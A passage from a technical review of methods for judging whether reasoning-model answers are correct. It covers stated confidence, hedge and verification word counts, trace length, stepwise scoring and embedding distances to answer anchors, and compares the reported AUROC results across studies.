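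Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and found that stated confidence was often above 85% even for wrong answers. They then varied the reasoning effort for Claude and o3-mini and examined the questions each model got wrong at every level. From low to high effort, the calibration error on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Because all of these answers were wrong, the calibration error equals the average stated confidence, so o3-mini stated more confidence in its wrong answers when it reasoned at higher effort. This makes stated confidence a worse estimate of correctness, but the increase is what one might expect if the model is reporting its commitment.

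Asking a fresh copy of each model to look for flaws in the trace reduced calibration error for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. Mei and colleagues did not measure AUROC, so the improvement could come from the critical prompt lowering every score rather than from better judgement about particular answers.

### Stated confidence with and without a trace

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested where a model's stated confidence comes from. The model may get it from an internal state that exists before any reasoning, or it may lack such access and need to write out some alternatives first, much as semantic entropy requires sampling many answers. If the first is right, stated confidence should still be informative without a reasoning trace.

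They ran R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 270 open-ended questions: 99 from GSM8K, 66 from TriviaQA, 40 from SimpleQA, 39 from MMLU with the options removed, and 26 from AIME. Their software closed each trace when it reached its length budget, and the model then gave an answer and a percentage. If the model tried to finish early, the software added "Wait," to make it continue. For comparison, they computed semantic entropy from ten short answers without reasoning, which together used about as many tokens as a 200-token trace. The table shows the AUROC of each score.

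| Questions | Stated confidence, no trace | Stated confidence, about 200 tokens | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 270 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Factual | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Mathematical | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The AUROC of stated confidence across all questions rose to 0.80 with up to 500 tokens of reasoning and reached 0.88 with the longest traces. Average confidence stayed near 95% for correct answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

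The factual questions are the most informative because accuracy on them barely changed, from 51% with no trace to 53% with 200 tokens, so the better AUROC can't be a side effect of solving more questions. The comparison with semantic entropy is harder to interpret because the two methods score different answers. On mathematics, semantic entropy scored answers given without reasoning, of which only 25% were right, while 56% of the answers given after 200 tokens of reasoning were right.

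Yoon and colleagues also added "Wait," to make reasoning models continue, but found no reliable gain in calibration. They extended traces that the models had already finished, whereas most of the improvement in Podolak and Verma's experiment came in the first 500 tokens. Both results make sense if a trace of ordinary length already covers most of the alternatives.

### A reader that sees only the trace

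Podolak and Verma next tested whether the trace alone was enough to reproduce the stated confidence. They had a different model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, list every candidate answer it could find in the trace. They then turned the list into a multiple-choice question and asked GPT-4o-mini which option the DeepSeek model would give as its final answer. Their score was the entropy of GPT-4o-mini's probabilities for the option letters. In their example, which asks where Charles Babbage was born, GPT-4o-mini gives Cambridge 90% and London 10%, for an entropy of 0.47 bits.

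With traces of about 3,400 tokens, the reader's score had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for the DeepSeek model's stated confidence. The rank correlation between the two scores had a magnitude of 0.57. The correlation was weak when the reader had no trace and grew stronger as the traces got longer.

The set-up probably helped the reader. The system prompt told the DeepSeek model to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, and a sample trace includes the words "My confidence is high". The reader may therefore have picked up explicit statements of confidence as well as the competing answers. The prompt for listing candidates also told GPT-4o-mini to include the correct answer, even if the trace never mentioned it. Questions where the trace left it out therefore got an extra option, which could have raised their entropy. An outsider wouldn't know the correct answer, and would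 also need a reader model that returns its probabilities.

Similar AUROCs also don't prove that two scores carry the same information. The reader's scores and the DeepSeek model's had a correlation of 0.57, so they often ranked questions differently, although some of the disagreement must come from models stating their confidence in coarse steps. A more direct test would check whether the model's report still helps to predict errors once the reader's score is known.

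Even with these reservations, the experiment makes a modest explanation of self-reports plausible. When a model reports 80% confidence, it may be summarising the alternatives visible in its trace, which any competent reader could do. An experiment by Yoon and colleagues also supports this explanation. They had GPT-4.1 remove the alternatives and backtracking from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer, and then asked the distilled model for its confidence again. On TriviaQA, the calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.161 and the AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734. Removing only the passage in which the model reasoned about its confidence had a smaller effect, giving a calibration error of 0.063 and an AUROC of 0.763. But on NonambigQA, another factual dataset, removing that passage lowered the AUROC slightly more than removing the alternatives did.

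Podolak and Verma go further and conclude that the model has no directly accessible sense of its uncertainty. This seems too strong, since their own figure for factual questions without a trace, 0.66, is well above chance. Yoon and colleagues tested the same model without a trace and got 0.689 on TriviaQA and 0.618 on NonambigQA. The model apparently has some information about its uncertainty before it reasons, and the trace adds a good deal more. A model trained to reason at length may also do unusually badly when it has to answer at once.

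If the model's report is mostly a summary of its reasoning trace, it is most useful when no one else can read the trace. A researcher with an open-weight model can give the trace to any reader and may gain little by asking the model itself. When a hosted model's trace is hidden, asking the model is one of the few ways a user can get any information about what the trace contains.

It also means that the strongest case for self-reports holds only for a single trace. The model's context contains every alternative it wrote down, but not those that would have come up in other samples. Podolak and Verma mention a known problem in which a model gives one answer with 100% confidence and then, in a second sample, a different answer with 95%. These numbers contradict each other as probabilities of being correct, but both could be accurate reports on their own traces, since each trace may have settled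 firmly on its answer.

### Scores bunched near the top

Models use very little of the confidence scale. In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, most reports were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, perhaps because the models imitated how people talk about confidence. On TriviaQA, the Qwen2.5 chat model tested by Yoon and colleagues put more than 80% of its answers in the classes centred on 85% and 95%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B spread its reports more widely but rarely went below 55%.

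Recalibration can't separate answers that have the same score, but changing the scale is one possible response. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that a scale from 0 to 20 works better than the usual 0 to 100. Models don't adapt well to every scale, though. When the lowest allowed value was 60, their reports still clustered near the top. Asking for several guesses can also improve calibration. In tests by Tian and colleagues, asking for four guesses instead of one reduced GPT-3.5's calibration error on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, from 0.234 to 0.065, but hardly changed its ability to rank answers. Reports can also be averaged over several samples, but this requires asking more than once.

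Another reply is that bunching does less harm than it seems to. If a model states 95% for nine in ten of its correct answers and four in ten of its wrong ones, and 85% for the rest, its AUROC is 0.75 with ties counted as half, even though it uses only two values. When Yoon and colleagues removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces on TriviaQA, the model stated almost nothing except 95% and 65%, but its AUROC rose from 0.782 to 0.837.

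Two confidence values can also rank answers well for a reason that doesn't generalise. Yoon and colleagues noticed that on multiple-choice questions, ordinary chat models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it wasn't, they chose the closest option and stated 85%. An answer's absence from the options is good evidence of a mistake, but open-ended questions have no options to check against.

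### Sensitivity to the prompt

Reports can also change with how and when the question is asked. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.126 between confidence given as an integer from 0 to 100 and confidence given in a second format, below the 0.60 it had set in advance as the minimum for treating stated confidence as a stable property of a model. When Zeng and colleagues moved the confidence question to a second turn, DeepSeek-R1's calibration error on SimpleQA rose from 0.324 to 0.551. On AIME, the same change reduced the error of the Qwen2.5-32B chat model from 0.752 to 0.289.

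Some other results are more reassuring. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for confidence between 0 and 1 in two different wordings on 100 queries, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. But the wordings were close paraphrases, so this was an easy test. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives stated confidence an average robustness score of 0.913 when the confidence prompt changes and 0.986 when only the answer prompt changes. Models of 32 billion parameters or fewer were less stable, particularly when they had to choose among labelled phrases. Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models had about the same average calibration under four prompting strategies, though the score for a particular answer could still differ between strategies.

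Part of the apparent instability may come from the experiments. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that studies that change the prompt usually change the answer too, so the model is rating a different answer. Ratings also vary from sample to sample. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) asked Claude repeatedly to rate its confidence on the same questions. The typical standard deviation was 0.021 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.127 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On questions like those in GPQA, a difference of 0.10 between two reports may be only sampling noise.

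*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified the components of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, that most affect its stated confidence. Six to eight of the top ten components were the same with three other wordings of the confidence question. The wordings thus seem to engage largely the same mechanism, but this doesn't make the resulting numbers interchangeable. A user who wants to compare answers should keep the wording, scale and timing fixed.

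### Uncertainty markers in the final answer

Models also express doubt without being asked for a number, through markers such as "I think" and "it is likely that". These appear in final answers, so users of hosted models can see them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether each marker corresponds to a consistent level of confidence. They didn't require a model to use markers as people do, because a user could learn, for example, that a model always writes "perhaps" when it is 90% confident.

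They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by drawing fresh responses to the same question and calculating the share that did not contradict it. A marker's value is the average over the sentences that contain it:

$$\text{value}(E) = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s \text{ containing } E} \text{conf}(s)$$

$E$ is the marker, $S$ is the number of sentences containing it, and $\text{conf}(s)$ is the confidence in sentence $s$. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its value is 0.7. The study uses agreement between samples as its reference, so it tests whether the markers reflect commitment rather than correctness.

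Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 datasets, telling them to use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain. Marker values estimated on part of a dataset predicted the confidence of other sentences from that dataset with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16. On a different dataset, the error was 0.12 to 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A marker's value therefore has to be estimated separately for each kind of task.

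The low errors within a dataset are also less impressive than they look, because the markers' values were close together and so easy to predict. The values' standard deviation was between 8% and 29% of their mean, depending on the model. Liu and Cohan told four of the models that they were good at judging their own uncertainty, which brought the values even closer together.

Most models ranked the markers in a similar order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from treating the absence of a hedge as a marker. When unhedged sentences were excluded, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not change for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, a user can take a hedge as a rough sign of weaker commitment, but has little reason to think that "probably" signals more commitment than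 "I think".

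## The view that the wording and length of one trace are enough

A reasoning trace records doubt as it comes up. For example, the model writes "maybe it's 24", tries a case, finds a mistake and starts again. If the text carries the confidence signal, as Podolak and Verma's experiment with a separate reader model suggests, a user who has the trace shouldn't need to ask the model anything further or generate more samples. The wording can also show wavering that a count of final answers misses.

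The cheapest way to use this evidence is to count words, or just tokens if the provider hides the text.

### How SelfDoubt counts doubt and checking

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, compare two kinds of language in a trace. Hedges such as "maybe" express doubt, and verification markers such as "let me check" show the model acting on that doubt. They reason that doubt matters less if the model goes on to check its work.

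To find these words, they asked four models, five times each, for 50 words that people use when they are unsure and 50 that people use when they are testing an answer. They kept the words that at least three of the models gave in at least three of their five runs. They then embedded the words and picked the ten in each list whose embeddings were closest to the list's average. The ten hedges include "possibly", "maybe", "probably" and "seems", and the ten verification markers include "check", "recheck" and "verifying".

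Models have their own ways of expressing doubt, so the next step adapts the lists to each model. Pandey and colleagues took 90 of a model's traces, without needing to know which answers were right, and extracted every phrase of one to three words that appeared in at least nine of them. For each phrase $g$ they computed

$$\Delta(g) = \cos(g, c_{\text{verify}}) - \cos(g, c_{\text{hedge}})$$

where $c_{\text{verify}}$ and $c_{\text{hedge}}$ are the average embeddings of the two lists. A phrase with a clearly positive value becomes a verification marker, one with a clearly negative value becomes a hedge, and the method ignores the rest. The cut-offs differ by model, and the researchers set them by looking at how the values were spread.

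If a trace contains $h$ hedges and $v$ verification markers, its hedge-to-verify ratio is

$$\text{HVR} = \frac{h}{v+1}$$

The full SelfDoubt score adds the model's stated confidence $V$. Since the two numbers are on different scales, the method first turns each into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below that model's average:

$$s = \frac{\mu_{\text{HVR}} - \text{HVR}}{\sigma_{\text{HVR}}} + \frac{V - \mu_V}{\sigma_V}$$

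(The published pseudocode has the wrong sign on the average ratio. This lowers all of a model's scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but it would matter to anyone who uses a fixed threshold.)

Here is an invented trace for the clock question:

> The minute hand passes the hour hand once an hour, so the answer is probably 24. But maybe the meetings are further apart than that. Let me check. The hands meet at 12:00 and next at about 1:05. I'll recheck by listing them: 12:00, 1:05, 2:11 and so on up to 10:55. That's 11 in 12 hours, so 22 a day seems right.

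If we count only words on the ten-word lists, the trace contains three hedges ("probably", "maybe", "seems") and two verification markers ("check", "recheck"), so the ratio is 3/(2 + 1) = 1. If the model states 90% confidence, its average ratio is 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and its average confidence is 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.10, then the score is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Without the two checking words, the ratio would be 3 and the score −0.5.

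Pandey and colleagues suggest accepting any answer whose trace has no hedges, and accepting the others if the score is at least 0. The trace above passes, and so does a trace that reads "The minute hand passes the hour hand once an hour, so 24", because it contains no hedges. The method also gives credit for the words "let me check" whether or not a real check follows.

### Tests on seven models

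Pandey and colleagues ran seven models on GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and BBH, a collection of varied reasoning puzzles. Of 5,455 answers, 1,384 (25.4%) came from traces with no hedges, and 96.1% of those were correct. Overall accuracy was about 80%, which implies that answers from traces with at least one hedge were right about three-quarters of the time. A hedge is therefore only weak evidence that an answer is wrong, even though having no hedges is strong evidence that it's right.

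| Model | Text available | Traces with no hedges | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Summary | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Full trace | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Full trace | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Full trace | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Full trace | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary | 0.9% | 57.1% (4 of 7) |

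One annotator re-examined the 54 answers in this group that the benchmarks marked wrong and judged that only eight were clear mistakes by the model. Counting only those eight as wrong would raise the accuracy to 99.4%, but the annotator didn't recheck the 1,330 answers marked right, some of which may also be misgraded.

The next table shows the average AUROC of each score over the 21 combinations of model and dataset. Semantic entropy used ten samples per question.

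| Score | All | Full traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDoubt | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.778 |
| Trace length plus stated confidence | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.788 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio alone | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Stated confidence alone | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.720 |
| Trace length alone | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.726 |

The ratio did about as well as asking the model for its confidence, so one trace can replace the question. Using both did better than either alone, so it helps to ask as well when possible. The lead of this combination over trace length plus stated confidence could be due to chance (p = 0.15), and on summaries, trace length plus stated confidence did better.

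The results on summaries are better than one might expect, given that a summariser can drop the lines that express doubt. For Claude, the ratio alone had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.84 across datasets. Gemini was the exception, with an AUROC of only about 0.64 for the ratio on two of the three datasets. Almost every Gemini summary contained something on its hedge list.

### Trace length

An even simpler score is length, with a longer trace taken to mean lower confidence. The theory is that a model that can't settle on an answer keeps writing. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested this on ten datasets with six reasoning models, all derived from Qwen2.5. Length's average AUROC was within 0.03 of stated confidence's. With the four larger models, adding the z-scores of length and stated confidence gave the best ranking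 in 110 of 120 cases. For the ordinary chat models, length was only weakly related to correctness.

Part of the explanation seems to be what Devic and colleagues call forking tokens. These are words that a model tends to write at points where many other words were also likely, so the text could easily have gone another way. "Maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" are examples. For the reasoning model OpenThinker2-32B, the number of forking tokens in a trace had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length. Counting just one word did almost as well, at 0.724, and on seven of the ten datasets the best word was "maybe". (They chose the best word for each dataset after seeing which answers were right, so this figure is slightly optimistic.)

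Longer traces may be wrong more often because hard questions take more steps and also produce more errors. Devic and colleagues checked this on 10,000 mathematics problems sorted by difficulty, and length still ranked answers better than chance within each level. But the difficulty ratings came from GPT-4o, so each level probably still mixes easier and harder problems. They also tested GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that divides the penalty for a wrong answer by its length, which might teach models to write longer wrong answers. After they removed this division, length was as useful as before, with an average AUROC of 0.591 compared with 0.585 under ordinary GRPO. Both figures are low, though, and come from a single small model after a short training run.

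### Questions of middling difficulty

Pandey and colleagues say that length is a useful signal only on questions of intermediate difficulty. They credit this claim to Devic and colleagues, but it comes from *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* by Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), who tested DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, both models were right about 70% of the time, and each additional 1,000 words of reasoning was associated with a drop in accuracy of 6.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3% for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam, where both were right about 9% of the time, length had no visible relationship with accuracy. This is probably because a model writes at length on questions far beyond its ability, whether or not it happens to reach the right answer.

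Devic and colleagues found a milder effect, in which length became less useful on harder problems but stayed better than chance at the hardest level they tested.

There is now good evidence that length still works on easy questions, and neither result shows otherwise. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight open models or modes on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The reasoning models were right about 95% of the time, yet length had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93 for every model. Gemma-3-27B had the highest AUROC despite having no reasoning training, so length can be informative without that training.

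Althoubi argues that the format of the answer matters more. Length had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions, where responses vary less in length. This could explain why length did poorly in the SelfDoubt tests, which used mostly multiple-choice questions. A more accurate claim would be that length fails on questions that are far too hard for the model and on formats where all the traces are about equally long.

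Even where length is a useful signal, a single long trace is weak evidence. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one on four benchmarks, but the two distributions overlapped substantially. A user also needs to know the model's normal trace length for that kind of task.

### Hedging as a habit of style

The main objection to this approach is that a model may write "maybe" only because it learned to from its training data. Training certainly changes how much models hedge. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the same OLMo-3-7B base model, one tuned for long reasoning and the other for ordinary instructions. The reasoning version expressed uncertainty in 33.1% of its responses, and the other in 1.0%. It seems very unlikely that the reasoning version was in doubt 33 times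 as often.

This makes raw hedge counts useless for comparing models, but SelfDoubt uses a separate word list for each model and scores each trace against that model's own average. In all 21 combinations, the ratio had an AUROC of at least 0.638 for separating a model's right answers from its wrong ones, which wouldn't happen if hedging were only a habit. Six of the seven models were also right at least 90% of the time when they didn't hedge, although the share of traces without hedges ranged from 4% to 53%.

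Without the adaptation to each model, which leaves only the twenty general words, the ratio's AUROC for Claude on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.834 to 0.700. The same word can also predict errors more strongly in one model than in another. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that when "guess" appeared in a trace on Omni-MATH, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 42% of its usual level, while Claude's was 80%. Some words that predict errors have little to do with doubt. Their list of 25 includes "four", "positions" and "combination", which probably mark problems in discrete mathematics, where both models did worst.

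A more serious problem is that hedge counts may only reflect length, since a longer trace has more room for every kind of word. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, Althoubi found that the number of hedges had an AUROC of 0.807, but this fell to 0.474, no better than chance, after removing the part that length could predict. But *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) controlled for length, model and question, and still found about 0.4 more hedges per 1,000 characters in wrong answers on H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles (p = 0.0007). On a second task the difference went the same way but could easily have been due to chance.

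This problem should affect the hedge-to-verify ratio less than a raw count, because longer traces contain more verification markers as well as more hedges. The rule of accepting every trace without hedges is probably affected more. If one sentence in ten contains a hedge, a trace of five sentences has a 59% chance of containing none, and a trace of fifty sentences has a 0.5% chance. The rule may therefore mostly select short traces, which tend to be correct anyway. Comparing traces of equal length with and without hedges would show whether the absence of hedges predicts correctness independently of length.

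Nyandwi and colleagues also sampled eight traces for each of 250 mathematics problems from Qwen3-4B, so that they could compare traces for the same question. In thinking mode, traces that expressed uncertainty were right about as often as traces that didn't (a difference of 0.6 percentage points). Traces in which the model corrected itself were right 26.7 points more often. GPT-4o labelled the traces with the correct answer in view, which may have inflated the result for self-correction, but the result for uncertainty suggests that hedging mainly shows which questions are hard for the model. Hedging is useful for deciding which answers to trust but less useful for telling whether a particular trace settled on its answer, and a model may go on hedging after it has settled.

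Nobody seems to have tested how easily changing the prompt would break the method. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt that discourages hedging could distort the ratio. Such a prompt could also let many wrong answers pass the no-hedge rule.

### Scoring each step against other traces

A word count gives a "maybe" about notation the same weight as a "maybe" about the answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, score each step by its content instead. They assume that correct solutions to a problem pass through the same key intermediate results, even if the order and wording differ. They therefore give a high score to a step that matches other correct traces and a low score to one found nowhere else.

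In the simpler version of the method, the software finds the most similar step in each correct trace and averages the similarities:

$$c(t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{T \in S} \max_{t' \in T} \text{sim}(t, t')$$

Here $t$ is the step we are scoring and $S$ is the set of correct traces. Suppose the clock question has three correct traces. The step "the hands meet 11 times in 12 hours" might have best matches of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85, for a score of 0.85. The step "the hands meet once an hour" might have 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for a score of 0.2.

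The second version turns each trace into a graph of intermediate results and the operations that link them. It finds the parts that a trace shares with correct traces and trains a small neural network to predict which steps belong to those parts. Its AUROC for telling good steps from bad ones was between 0.58 and 0.81 across three models and three datasets. On MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require several linked facts, Liu and colleagues also showed models the step scores for answers they had got wrong. This raised the rate of successful corrections by up to 13.5% compared with just telling the model its answer was wrong.

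The method scores each step of one trace, but it needs several traces to do so. Liu and colleagues sampled 20 per question and used the known answers to pick out the correct ones. The simpler version needs such a set for every new question. The trained network can score a single new trace, but only after training on 2,000 others.

A user who doesn't know the right answer can treat the majority answer as correct. On MoreHopQA, this substitution lowered the graph version's AUROC only from 0.808 to 0.784 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but from 0.647 to 0.573 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose majority answers were often wrong. If most of a model's traces include the false claim that the hands meet once an hour, that step will get a high score and the correct step a low one.

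## The view that embeddings of the trace show which answer it settles on

In their stepwise method, Liu and colleagues compare each step of a trace with steps from other traces. Another option is to compare the trace directly with the candidate answers. If the reasoning about the clock is settling on 22, its later passages should be closer in meaning to "22 times a day" than to "24 times a day", and an embedding model can measure the difference. Unlike a count of hedges, which shows only that the model expressed doubt, these distances show which answer the text is closest to. They also vary continuously, so they produce fewer ties than a vote among a few samples.

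*Landscape of Thoughts* (2025) presents an early version of this idea. It calculates the distance from each stage of a trace to every answer choice and plots the path on a two-dimensional map. But it uses the reasoning model itself to calculate the distances, which an outsider with only the text can't do. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, by Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, uses a separate embedding model instead, so its method needs only the text.

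### From windows of text to a probability

The method starts from a multiple-choice question but hides the options from the model, because models use options as clues. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that large models did much better when they could reason about the options than when they had to produce an answer of their own. A trace that discussed each option would also contain the wording of all of them, making the distances hard to interpret.

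The procedure has five steps:

1. The prompt gives the model the question and tells it to think step by step before answering. The researchers draw four replies at a temperature of 0.7.
2. Software cuts each reply into overlapping windows of 30 words, with a new window starting every 15 words.
3. An embedding model, Google's gemini-embedding-001, turns each window into a vector of 3,072 numbers. It does the same for the text of each option, and these vectors are the answer anchors.
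4. For each trace, the software measures the cosine distance from the penultimate window to each anchor, then averages the distances over the four traces.
5. A softmax turns the average distances into probabilities.

A trace of 300 words has 19 windows. The last covers words 271 to 300, and the penultimate one covers words 256 to 285. The researchers chose the penultimate window in advance because the last one often just states the answer. That choice excludes only the final 15 words, so a longer concluding sentence would still be partly inside the window.

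If $w^{(k)}$ is the embedding of the penultimate window of trace $k$ and $a_j$ is the anchor for option $j$, the average distance and the probability are

$$D_j = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} d\left(w^{(k)}, a_j\right), \qquad P_j = \frac{e^{\beta D_j}}{\sum_i e^{\beta D_i}}$$

The slope $\beta$ is the only number to fit. It is negative if nearer options are more likely to be correct. Here is an example with four options and a slope of −25:

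| Option | Average distance | Weight relative to the nearest option | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The method picks option A with a confidence score of 0.58. Only the differences between distances matter, so adding 0.10 to all four would change nothing. With a slope of −50, the same distances would give A a score of 0.83.

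Boubnovski Martell and colleagues justify the softmax with Bayes' rule. Let $\omega_j$ be how many times more probable the trace would be if option $j$ were correct than if it were not. If all the options are equally likely beforehand and exactly one is correct, the probability that option $j$ is correct given the trace is

$$P(j \mid \text{trace}) = \frac{\omega_j}{\sum_i \omega_i}$$

The last step assumes $\ln \omega_j = \beta D_j$, which gives the softmax above. The researchers call the score a heuristic approximation and don't claim that a trace's true likelihood falls off exponentially with its distance from an anchor.

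Averaging over four traces also makes the score combine how firmly each trace commits to an answer with how much the traces agree. Suppose the only options are 22 and 24. Two traces each have a distance of 0.28 from 22 and 0.36 from 24, and the other two have the reverse. With a slope of −25, each trace alone would give its nearest option a probability of 0.88. But the average distances are both 0.32, so the combined score is 0.50, which reflects only the disagreement between the traces. Measuring the commitment of a single trace would require skipping the averaging.

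### Results on medical and science questions

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues ran their main tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using two sets of four-option questions. MedQA has 1,273 questions from US medical licensing exams, and GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. They fitted the slope on four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested every question. When they fitted all the questions at once, the slopes were between −22 and −30 and clearly different from zero.

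They also combined the distance score with four others: the share of traces with an identical short answer, the average similarity of those short answers, the average distance between consecutive windows, and whether Gemini and Claude most often gave the same answer. The table shows the AUROC of the distance score, the combined score, and the combined score without the distance score.

| Dataset and model | Distance score alone | All five scores | The four others |
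|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Gemini | 0.821 | 0.826 | 0.577 |
| MedQA, Claude | 0.753 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| GPQA, Gemini | 0.710 | 0.701 | 0.560 |
| GPQA, Claude | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.605 |

Removing the distance score lowers the AUROC by 0.12 to 0.25, while adding the other scores to it hardly helps. But this comparison favors the distance score, because the agreement measure counts only identical strings and so treats two phrasings of the same diagnosis as a disagreement. When the researchers matched answers to options before counting, agreement alone had an AUROC of 0.69 for Gemini and 0.75 for Claude on GPQA. The drop therefore shows that the distances carry information, but it doesn't show that agreement between samples carries none.

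The average distance between consecutive windows, which measures how much a trace moves around in embedding space, had an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.59. Wavering might make a trace move more, but a trace can also move a lot because the problem has many parts, so the amount of movement means little without a fixed point to measure it from.

The distance score doesn't seem to merely reflect trace length, since controlling for length changed its AUROC by at most 0.008. Windows of 20 to 40 words gave similar results, but the signal weakened with windows shorter than 15 words or longer than 50.

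### Why the anchors must come from outside the trace

The choice of anchor matters far more than any other setting. On GPQA, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues kept the traces and the softmax the same but replaced the option texts with two kinds of anchor taken from the model's own output. This is the AUROC with each:

| Anchor | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The text of each option | 0.710 | 0.750 |
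| The last 2,000 characters or so of each trace | 0.479 | 0.450 |
| The short final answer of each trace | 0.437 | 0.319 |

An anchor taken from the end of a trace overlaps with the window the method measures, so the distance is small whatever the trace contains. Short final answers also make poor anchors, because the four traces often end in the same phrase. The anchors then have the same embedding, and distance can't distinguish between them.

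Under this second explanation, the AUROC would be about 0.5, well above the observed 0.319. With these anchors, Claude's wrong answers tended to score higher than its right ones. Perhaps a trace is especially close to its own answer when it repeats that answer without much analysis, but the experiment doesn't test this. Either way, a user can't treat a trace's closeness to its own conclusion as a measure of confidence.

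Separate experiments with images, audio and video point in the same direction. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, used the model's own final answer as the anchor for what they call answer convergence. If $\mu$ is the average similarity between the steps and the answer, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the averages for the first and second halves of the trace, the score is

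$$S = 0.6\,\mu + 0.4 \cdot \frac{s_2 - s_1 + 1}{2}$$

Suppose the average similarity is 0.80, rising from 0.76 in the first half of the trace to 0.84 in the second. The score is 0.696. If the similarity stayed at 0.80 throughout, the score would be 0.680, so the trace's movement towards its answer adds only 0.016.

Ghinassi and colleagues' results also show that the internal shape of a trace is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. They drew six answers per question and weighted each answer's vote by its trace's score. Weighting by the convergence score gave an average AUROC of 0.595 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 0.652 for MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model, compared with 0.593 and 0.656 for unweighted votes. They also tested the similarity between consecutive steps, which resembles the movement measure above. Among questions with the same vote share, where votes alone can't distinguish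 right answers from wrong ones, this similarity had an average AUROC of 0.53 for Gemini and 0.54 for MiniCPM.

They also tried using the question's own images and sound as anchors, reasoning that good reasoning should stay close to the evidence. To test this, they swapped in media from other questions. For both models, the average AUROC of this grounding score was 0.027 higher with the correct media than with the swapped media. These anchors therefore carry some information, but the score's AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.54 even with the correct media.

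The anchors can also be text other than the options themselves. In a further test, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a short paragraph for each option asserting that the option is correct, and used the embeddings of these paragraphs as anchors for five of Gemini's traces. The AUROC was 0.862 on MedQA, 0.753 on GPQA and 0.722 on MMLU-Pro, with a little under 200 questions from each. Adding distances to the option texts raised these figures to 0.889, 0.782 and 0.779. The results aren't directly comparable with the main test, because this test measured how well the score predicted whether the most common answer among the traces was right. Still, a paragraph of argument may well match a 30-word window of reasoning better than a two-word option does.

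### Embedding methods without anchors

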